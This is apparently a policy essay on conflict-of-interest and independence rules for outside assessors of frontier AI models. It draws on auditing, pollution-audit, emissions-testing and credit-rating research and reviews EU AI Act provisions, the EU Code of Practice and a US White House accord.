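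Some other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has an interest in defending his own result, but the point fits AI assessment, where a biased report is more likely to contain a generous judgement than a lie. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied a similar coin-jar market and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This offers little reassurance for frontier AI, where the client is usually the developer and competition could favour lenient assessors.

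In all these experiments, the person who received the disclosure could only decide how far to believe the advice, but a US contracting officer or an EU notifying authority can refuse the assessor. Disclosure is worth requiring because it gives these officials the facts they need to enforce stricter rules, though it protects readers of a published report much less.

### Separate teams and the adviser who becomes a judge

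An assessor could keep its consulting business and assign consulting and assessment to different people. This makes sense if the problem starts with individuals who do both jobs. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) presents evidence that it can.

Their first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The valuations made by the company's auditors were also more favorable to it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

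An eight-point gap is modest, but the groups differed only in a line about who had hired them. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

The other two experiments are closer to the case of an assessor that also sells advice. Each had 112 participants, mostly young adults, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. The advisers helped their own side value a company. They also gave the experimenters a private estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In one experiment, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among buyers' advisers. In the other, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

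The advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly by whether they received a fixed fee, received a share of the client's gains, or hoped for more work from the client. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client made no significant difference either. But each experiment had only 56 advisers, so moderate effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

Advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the last experiment, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by $1.1 million, but those estimates were $2.4 million above the experts' figure. This fits the argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. If so, penalties for deliberate dishonesty will miss much of the problem.

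These results support a rule that nobody who has advised a developer may assess its models soon afterwards. They don't show that a colleague who gave no advice would also be biased, which is the best argument for separate advisory and assessment teams. Separate teams also let a firm keep all its experts. But, like the firewalls in US procurement, they don't stop the firm from earning income from the client.

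The UK has ordered its Big Four firms to run their audit and consulting practices separately by June 2024. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, found only mixed survey evidence on whether internal barriers reassure outsiders. They list the effect on the audits themselves as a question for future research.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley bans

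US law went further than separating teams after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that auditors' non-audit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, while audits grew by 9%. When Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen had been both its auditor and one of its consultants.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling certain services to a listed company while auditing it. The firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or do its actuarial work. It also may not run the client's internal audit, act as its manager or recruiter, sell it investment services, or provide legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit. Most of these services would leave auditors checking their own firm's work or taking the client's side.

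Auditors may still provide other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves them in advance. The SEC, the US securities regulator, gave these committees a central role in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the rules it adopted in 2003 to carry out the Act.

The ban covers only services sold to companies the firm audits. An audit firm may still sell any of these services to other companies, which is how large accounting firms can keep large consulting businesses.

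### Two studies of fees with opposite results

In February 2001, US companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for other work, so the first large studies came out at about the same time as the Act. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, found signs of harm. MIT Sloan Management Review describes their sample as 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. More than 95% bought other services from their auditor, although the data the SEC had been using suggested about a quarter did.

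Companies that spent relatively more on these services were more likely to report profits that exactly met analysts' forecasts or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast was 8% higher in the top quarter of relative spending than in the bottom quarter. The heavy buyers also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from unusual accounting choices rather than cash. No such pattern appeared for another target, a slight increase on the previous year's profit.

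DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. They found no significant link between these warnings and fees for non-audit services, audit fees or total fees. They attribute this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain from pleasing a client.

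Both studies could be right. An auditor might let a client move a cent of profit from one quarter to another, which may be legal, but still warn of a likely bankruptcy. Quick and colleagues explain the limits of researchers' measures.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinions | Whether the auditor was willing to publish very bad news | They matter only for companies in trouble, and the auditor's advice may have helped the client recover |
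| Discretionary accruals | Whether profits depend unusually on managers' judgement | The estimates are rough, and the judgement may be honest |
| Just meeting a profit target | Whether companies seem to be nudging their results | Some companies reach the target through better business |
| Restatements (later corrections of audited accounts) | Whether the auditor approved accounts that were wrong | They are rare |
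| Share prices and borrowing costs | Whether investors trust the audit | Many other events affect them, and investors may be mistaken |

Restatements are probably the best of these, and auditors and investors in one survey rated them the best public sign of a poor audit. A rough equivalent for a model evaluation is when someone discovers a dangerous ability after an assessor has reported that the model lacked it.

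### What later studies found

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. The results on actual audit quality were mixed, and the most common finding was no significant effect. Tax advice was sometimes associated with better audits, but most of the British studies found worse audits where fees for other work were higher. The reviewers warn that journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the true link may be even weaker than the published studies suggest.

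The evidence on trust is clearer. Most studies found that investors and lenders had less confidence in an audit when the auditor earned more from other work. The reviewers conclude that banning selected services is justified because it protects confidence, but that banning all non-audit services to audit clients would be "unnecessarily strict".

Consulting may harm audit quality even though studies have found no clear effect. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that the usual measures are too weak to detect any damage. The studies also measure only the net effect. An auditor who advises a client may understand its business better and so find more errors, but may also be less willing to report them. Even if these two effects cancel out in financial auditing, they may not in the assessment of AI models.

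Some studies in the review found harm before Sarbanes-Oxley that later shrank or disappeared. One of them, by Causholli and colleagues, linked more aggressive accounting to services that clients went on to buy in later years, but found this link only before the Act. The bans may have helped, but the Act also brought in a new oversight board and tougher penalties, so these results can't isolate the effect of the bans.

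### Banning advice to the whole industry

A ban on advising anyone in the industry would create firms that specialize in assessment. The European Commission proposed a similar rule in 2011, which would have barred large audit firms with many major clients from selling anything but audits. The EU instead banned a list of services and capped fees for the rest at 70% of the client's average audit fees over three years.

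The best evidence for a broader ban is that other services may distract auditors from their audits. Beardsley and colleagues, cited in the same review, found more restatements at clients of US audit offices that concentrated on other services. Such an office may give its best people and most of its attention to the more profitable work. Banning those services only for audited clients would not prevent this, because the office could still sell them to others. But a single line of research is weak support for closing every consulting practice.

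The case for forbidding advice to other developers is stronger in frontier AI than in industries where an assessor's clients are unrelated, because the few frontier developers compete directly and each may be the assessor's next client. An assessor that advises one of them has the same conflict as the data seller when it assesses another. Advice to hospitals, banks or governments usually creates no such conflict. A drafter could therefore forbid assessors from advising any frontier developer but let them advise the rest of the AI market, which would be a narrower ban than the strict reading of the consultancy ban in Article 31.

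### Shares and waiting periods

Shares in a developer give an assessor a direct interest in the verdict, and selling them removes it. The SEC's rules on auditors' investments, updated in 2000 in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, forbid direct investments in an audit client by the firm, the audit team, its superiors and certain colleagues, and their spouses and dependants. This goes well beyond the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to bar only lead auditors. Similar rules for AI assessors would be hardest on people with hard-to-sell shares in a private developer. The rules could give them time to sell and keep them off that developer's assessments until they do.

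Rules on ownership can also forbid harmless ties. When the SEC (2020) relaxed some of its requirements, it explained that certain relationships had broken the rules without necessarily impairing the auditor's objectivity. Investors who buy into the assessor raise a separate concern. In August 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, was considering how private equity affects audit independence (Cohn, 2026).

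Waiting periods can apply to job moves in either direction. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm cannot audit a client for about a year if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer. The three-year wait in the EU's medical device rules covers the opposite move, from manufacturer to assessor. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both ways for frontier AI. Three years would be too long for most technical staff, because an engineer who waited that long would know mainly about models that the developer had already replaced. A year might be enough for the move into assessment. The move to a developer probably deserves at least as much attention, given the job talks between METR's evaluator and Anthropic.

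### Whether to ban consulting

The evidence shows that people who have taken one side find it hard to judge neutrally, and that outsiders trust an audit less when the auditor has other business with the client. It does not show that consulting for a client generally makes audits worse. Bias and lost trust both matter more for frontier models than for company accounts, because much of a model assessment still depends on the assessor's judgement, while accountants follow detailed standards and a public board inspects their work.

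That is enough to justify banning the assessor's whole corporate group from advising the developer under assessment or its direct rivals. The ban should continue for some time after the report, because the hope of a consulting contract could otherwise influence the verdict. It should not stop assessors from explaining the faults they find, since a developer that learns only that its safeguards failed will struggle to repair them.

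The main objection to forbidding outside work is that assessors who never build models or advise developers will fall behind the technology. Developers keep many of their methods secret and change them quickly. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for, or when an explanation for a missing test result is implausible.

But assessors who are barred from consulting can still do technical work. They can train models for research, study the internals of models whose weights are public, and write their own testing software. A consultant learns about a developer mostly by seeing its systems and talking to its staff, and a law can give assessors the same access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine a model's internals and training process, the developer's use of computing power, and its governance records, and interview its staff. An assessor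 with such access to several developers might learn more about current methods than a consultant to one of them. If it lacked a skill, it could hire a subcontractor or work with other assessors, as the same paper suggests.

The reply is weaker for skills that people can learn only by training a model at the largest scale, because few organisations other than frontier developers can afford this. Assessors will have to recruit some of the developers' former employees. During the waiting period, a recruit could explain to colleagues how such systems usually work but take no part in judging the former employer. A legislator who borrows from Article 31 should also narrow its ban on design and development to commercial products, so that assessors can build models for their own research.

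## Deciding who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor that sells its shares, closes its consulting business and keeps former developer staff off the job still depends on the companies it judges if they pay its fees. In the EU system, the provider picks its notified body under Article 43 and can pick a different one next time. PIP kept TÜV Rheinland for more than twelve years. Article 31 allows this arrangement, and most professions consider it normal. IESBA, which writes the international ethics code for auditors, states in *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) that a fee the client negotiates and pays "creates a self-interest threat" to the auditor's independence. The code still permits such fees, on the ground that people who rely on company accounts generally accept them.

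The harm the fee does is hard to measure because usually nobody knows what an honest report would have contained, but researchers in India found a way.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half the plants in two regions, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

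The court had already written rules against conflicts of interest. Each four-person audit team needed specified qualifications and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and its reports for other plants would become void. These rules applied to every auditor in the study, including those in the control group.

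They had little effect. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors must have invented at least part of their data. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one.

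| | Old system (control group) | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None, until the researchers made some for their own use late in the second year | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks |
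| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

The re-checks in the control group showed that the old system was unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant measured in boiler chimneys. That included 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspiciously good. The re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

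The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a plant as compliant when the plant had not chosen it. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors moving to the better-paid work.

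The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator treated violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant just over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly. The average drop also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. It shrinks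 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings, though they give reasons to think the readings were real.

### Why the parts of the package work together

The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately, so it cannot show how much random assignment, the re-checks, the central fund and the bonus each contributed to the improvement. Two comparisons that were not randomized offer some clues. When the bonus began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system but not in the control group. Auditors in the control group also seem to have become more accurate after a recent re-check at one of their plants.

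Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would probably do little alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient. Re-checks have a similar weakness if the plant chooses, because auditors known to be lenient still win clients. If auditors are assigned at random but not re-checked, they can invent the readings and keep the higher fee, or take a bribe. A legislator who copied only the central fund would therefore have little reason to expect the results from Gujarat.

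The experiment shows that false reporting can be widespread when the client chooses and pays the assessor, even with limits on workload and years of service and a severe penalty on paper. It doesn't prove that ordinary independence rules are useless, because the regulator hardly enforced the ones it had, and a European authority might do better.

Pollution is easier to re-check than a frontier model, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. Some model tests can also be repeated. If an assessor reports that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, another team could rerun a random fifth of the 50, provided that the developer kept the same version of the model and gave the second team the same access. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have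 a reason to give the conventional answer and leave out an unusual concern. A bonus for accuracy is therefore best limited to results that someone can reproduce. For findings that rest on judgment, a second team could read the evidence and publish its disagreements, with no effect on anyone's pay.

### Competition for customers who want to pass

Some proposals for private assessment of AI rely on competition between assessors to keep standards high. But the customer in an inspection often wants to pass, so competition could lead assessors to be more lenient.

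Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Most also did repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year. On average, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 after the researchers allowed for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, a station with one more rival passed roughly one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

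Two findings make it unlikely that cleaner cars in dense areas explain the result. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded more strongly to competition than older stations did.

Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of their self-diagnosis checks incomplete, which made it easier for a mechanic to erase a fault code and pass the car before the fault reappeared. Newer cars were allowed only one incomplete check. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points per rival and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A test that is hard to manipulate may therefore protect against commercial pressure even when the customer chooses the tester. This favours fixed test procedures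 for frontier models where the risk allows them, though a developer that knows the test could train a model to do well on it.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies are a rare case in which the payer changed while the work stayed much the same. Investors once paid for ratings of corporate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

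The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by one category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. It occurred only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

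Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It reinterprets the rise in ratings as a sign that the ratings had become more informative. One possible reason is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired. If so, a developer might also be more open with an assessor it chose, and a law that removes that choice should give the assessor a legal right to information.

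Charging the people who rely on the assessment would not remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that ratings can favour the investors who pay for them, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors in the rated company reduces the bias. A bank that has built its services on a frontier model might likewise prefer a reassuring report.

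Evidence from factory audits fits the results from Gujarat and New York. Western brands commonly require their suppliers to meet standards for working conditions, and private auditors check whether they do. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company, at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. The study did not assign payers at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

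The same study found fewer reported violations when the team included someone who had audited that factory before, or when the team had less experience or training. Replacing assessors often will prevent cosy relationships, but it will also remove people who have learned how a developer works. The law could let a firm stay for several years but require it to change the individual assessors.

### How much one client matters

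Ethics codes for accountants mostly deal with fees by measuring how much of a firm's income comes from one client. If an assessor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and all six paid the same, each would provide 16.7% of the assessor's income.

That is already above the warning level in the IESBA code. When an audit client in which the public has a strong interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues its opinion would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. If so, it must arrange one. After five such years the firm must resign unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the work. For other clients the level is 30% for five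 years running. The firm must then arrange an outside review, before or after it issues its opinion, if one would reduce the threat enough, but the code sets no deadline for resigning. ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients*, from the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, confirms the 15% threshold.

Seven equal clients would each account for 14.3% of the fees. With six, at least one client must exceed the 15% level however the fees are divided, because the largest share cannot be less than a sixth (16.7%). In practice the fees would also be unequal, since some developers release more models than others. The table compares two hypothetical assessors that each earn $10 million a year from the six companies and nothing from anyone else.

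| | Equal fees | Unequal fees |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee from each client | $1.67 million | $4 million, $2.5 million, $1.5 million, $1 million, $0.5 million and $0.5 million |
| Largest client's share of income | 16.7% | 40% |
| Clients above 15% | Six | Two |
| Extra income from elsewhere needed to bring every client down to 15% | $1.1 million | $16.7 million |

The assessor with equal fees could solve its problem with one modest government contract. The other assessor would have to earn more from other clients than from all six companies combined. If each assessor employed 30 people, losing its largest client would eliminate the equivalent of five jobs at the assessor with equal fees and 12 at the other.

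UK rules are stricter. According to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, a firm must take further steps once a listed client provides more than 5% of its income. An assessor would need 20 clients paying equal fees to keep each at 5% of its income, and frontier AI does not have 20 comparable developers.

A limit of this kind is useful because it makes an assessor notice when it depends on one client to survive. It also gives the authority a number to check, which Article 31 does not. But it addresses only the fear of losing one client. In Gujarat, a team auditing a full load of 15 plants that paid equal fees would have earned less than 7% of its audit income from each, well below the international warning level. The auditors still misreported, probably because all the plants wanted much the same thing and a firm known to be strict would have struggled to get work from any of them.

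If a public fund paid the fees, the assessor would get all of its income from one payer and fail every test of dependence, even though the fund might have no interest in a favourable verdict. The IESBA code similarly treats it as relevant whether an independent third party, such as a regulator, sets the fee. A law for frontier models should therefore apply its percentage limit only to money from developers and their investors, and address the fund's independence separately.

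### Letting a public body assign the assessor

Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer is the change with the best evidence behind it, as long as it comes with re-checks and a guaranteed fee. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear security and finance. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient in the hope of being hired again, and those appointed by a public body to have more reason to do good work. They add that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts, for example because they also sell consulting. Public appointment therefore has to be combined with limits on outside work.

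An official who chooses the assessor can pick a lenient one. Drawing at random from a list of qualified firms largely prevents this and makes it pointless to lobby over a particular assignment. However, the draw may pick a specialist in biological weapons when the main worry is hacking. The body could reduce this risk by keeping separate lists for different skills and drawing from each, if there are enough firms to fill them.

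Yearly draws would also be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, as is surely true of a frontier developer. Three years might be reasonable, with some of the individuals changing during that time.

The developer should be able to object to an assessor for a stated reason, such as a competitor's investment in the assessor, and the public body should rule on the objection. If the developer could object without giving a reason, it could reject every firm known for finding faults and so regain much of the choice of assessor.

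### A levy and a clearing house

If the developer no longer chooses the assessor, it can still fund the work through a levy. The money would go into a common pool, from which each assessor would receive a set fee. A developer unhappy with a report could not then punish its assessor by withholding the next payment. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the plants in the new system did not pay for their audits. There is no obvious reason a levy would make auditors less honest, but companies that have to pay into a fund usually want a say in how the money is spent.

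The fee has to cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit had fallen below the cost of taking the measurements, and the central fund paid nearly twice that price. A levy for frontier models would need to pay for skilled staff, computing power and re-checks. Setting the levy by a formula in law, based for example on the computing power a developer uses for training, would be safer than relying on a budget that developers renegotiate every year.

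*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse, a central office that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. An industry fee would fund the system. The memo argues that private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

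Of the American proposals, this is the closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, but the fee is "opt-in". A developer that expected a harsh report could decline to join, or threaten to leave. With six members paying equal amounts, one departure would remove a sixth of the pool. The clearing house would then risk losing income by displeasing developers, as individual assessors do now, and might accredit undemanding firms to keep its members. Congress could make the fee compulsory for every developer above a certain size. If that is politically impossible, it could at least make membership a condition of selling frontier models to the federal government.

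An administration that can pressure a federal agency can probably also pressure a federally supervised clearing house. Random assignment would protect individual audits, but the administration could still influence which firms are on the list. Fixed terms for the board and published reasons for each accreditation would help, though neither would stop a determined government.

### Making insurers bear the loss

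Another way to make an assessor careful is to make it lose money when it is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license to assess frontier developers. It objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs, as under the FRONTIER Act now before Congress. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepted a weak safety claim would risk its own capital.

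The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, but a lenient insurer would have to pay the claim if the model later caused harm, whereas an ordinary assessor would keep its fee. LawAI, a legal research institute that republished the essay, points out that insurers also want to reduce risks so they can offer cheaper policies and win customers. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and installed devices that monitor driving.

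Car insurers, however, have records of millions of accidents, while frontier AI has no comparable history of large losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls they describe exist. It compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, a market that took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI, but a developer's insurer would face at least as much uncertainty.

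The largest risks are the hardest to insure. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Managers may also collect premiums for years before a rare event reveals that they charged too little. Trout (2024) proposes that the government take the insurer's place for the most serious risks. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a public programme and pay a fee based on their risk. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed humanity or its future.

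Both versions would still need someone to examine the models, because an insurer can't set a sensible premium without knowing how dangerous they are. Compulsory insurance would mainly change who hires the assessor. That could be an improvement for moderate harms with a clear legal claim, such as fraud or damage to a company's systems. But compulsory insurance is too weak to replace a public duty to assess models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

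### Using public assessors

The government could also do the testing itself. A public assessor does not depend on developers for fees or future contracts. It can also handle classified information about weapons, which a private firm may not be allowed to see.

Stein and colleagues recommend public involvement mainly for the most dangerous and sensitive tests, particularly those that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could run tests that need only the model's answers and audit a developer's security and management. In their comparison, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with severe risks, sensitive information and a few large companies. Frontier AI resembles those industries, though the comparison does not measure which division of the work made people safer.

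The main obstacle is finding enough expert staff. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of people for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, and calls the figure a rough first approximation. Governments hire slowly and usually pay far less than AI developers. A public assessor with too few experts would have to rely on the developer's explanations, or on outside contractors whose conflicts of interest it would have to check.

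Public employees can also want jobs at the companies they test, and ministers may want a national champion to release its model on time. A law creating a public assessor would need to set waiting periods for departing staff, provide a budget that does not depend on a yearly political decision, and let the assessor publish its findings without a minister's approval. Occasional re-checks by a private firm would also help, since a government laboratory can be wrong for years if nobody else is allowed to repeat its tests.

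## What independence terms bind frontier model assessors today

As of December 2026, most outside assessors of frontier models work on terms that the developers wrote. The EU is a partial exception because the European Commission can send its own experts to examine a model. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to license assessors much as the EU admits notified bodies, but none has become law. The arrangements differ in which ties they bar and in who chooses, pays, and can remove the assessor.

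### The European Commission's own experts

A developer doesn't need a notified body's certificate to sell a frontier model in the EU. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, the developer itself must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises this work.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer has supplied too little information to show that it complies with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual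 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 gives the developer no say in who the experts are and no power to dismiss them. The Commission appoints them and so presumably pays them. Unlike an ordinary notified body, an expert therefore has no reason to fear losing the developer as a client.

The experts must also meet the criteria in Article 68, which sets up the scientific panel. They need expertise, an ability to work objectively, and independence from "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is broader than Article 31 because it covers AI companies with no stake in the model under evaluation. For example, a professor who advises a small firm selling a medical chatbot might not qualify to examine a frontier model. Like Article 31, Article 68 does not define independence and leaves a gap for investors, so an expert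 who works for a fund with shares in several developers might qualify on a literal reading.

Under the Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025, the panel has up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone and requires each to publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The Commission keeps some influence through renewal, since a member who wants a second term may hesitate to embarrass it.

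Article 92 requires experts from outside the panel to meet the Article 68 criteria, but the duty to publish a declaration is in a separate paragraph that refers only to panel members. The Commission could easily close this small gap by writing the same duty into an outside expert's terms of appointment, and a legislator who copied these articles should extend the duty to everyone who does an evaluation.

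The larger limitation is that the AI Office is allowed to evaluate models but never required to. Even if its experts have no conflicts of interest, they might not examine a particular model before its release, or ever.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

More regular outside testing depends on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must know the risk they are testing for, have experience testing models, and be able to keep confidential information secure.

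The developer finds and hires its evaluators, and explains its choice to the AI Office by citing their qualifications. The Code does not limit how much stock an evaluator may own in the developer or how much of the evaluator's income may come from the developer. It also sets no waiting period for the developer's former employees. Much therefore depends on what the AI Office will accept as independent.

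A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

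The exception for a failed search lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator, and a search is more likely to fail when more ties disqualify evaluators. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore benefit from a strict reading of "independent". A legislator could remove this benefit by having the AI Office name an evaluator whenever a developer's search fails.

The Code protects evaluators' work in two ways. A signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same tests. When a signatory gives evaluators' reports to the AI Office, it must also leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality they agreed to.

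Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has made no promise under the Code to hire outside evaluators. It still has to meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission can still examine its models under Article 92.

### What the White House Accord requires

The US government has asked developers for much less detail. Major AI developers signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, and takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

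The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists three tasks for each company by 31 December: hiring an external auditor, forming an internal team to monitor model safety, and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

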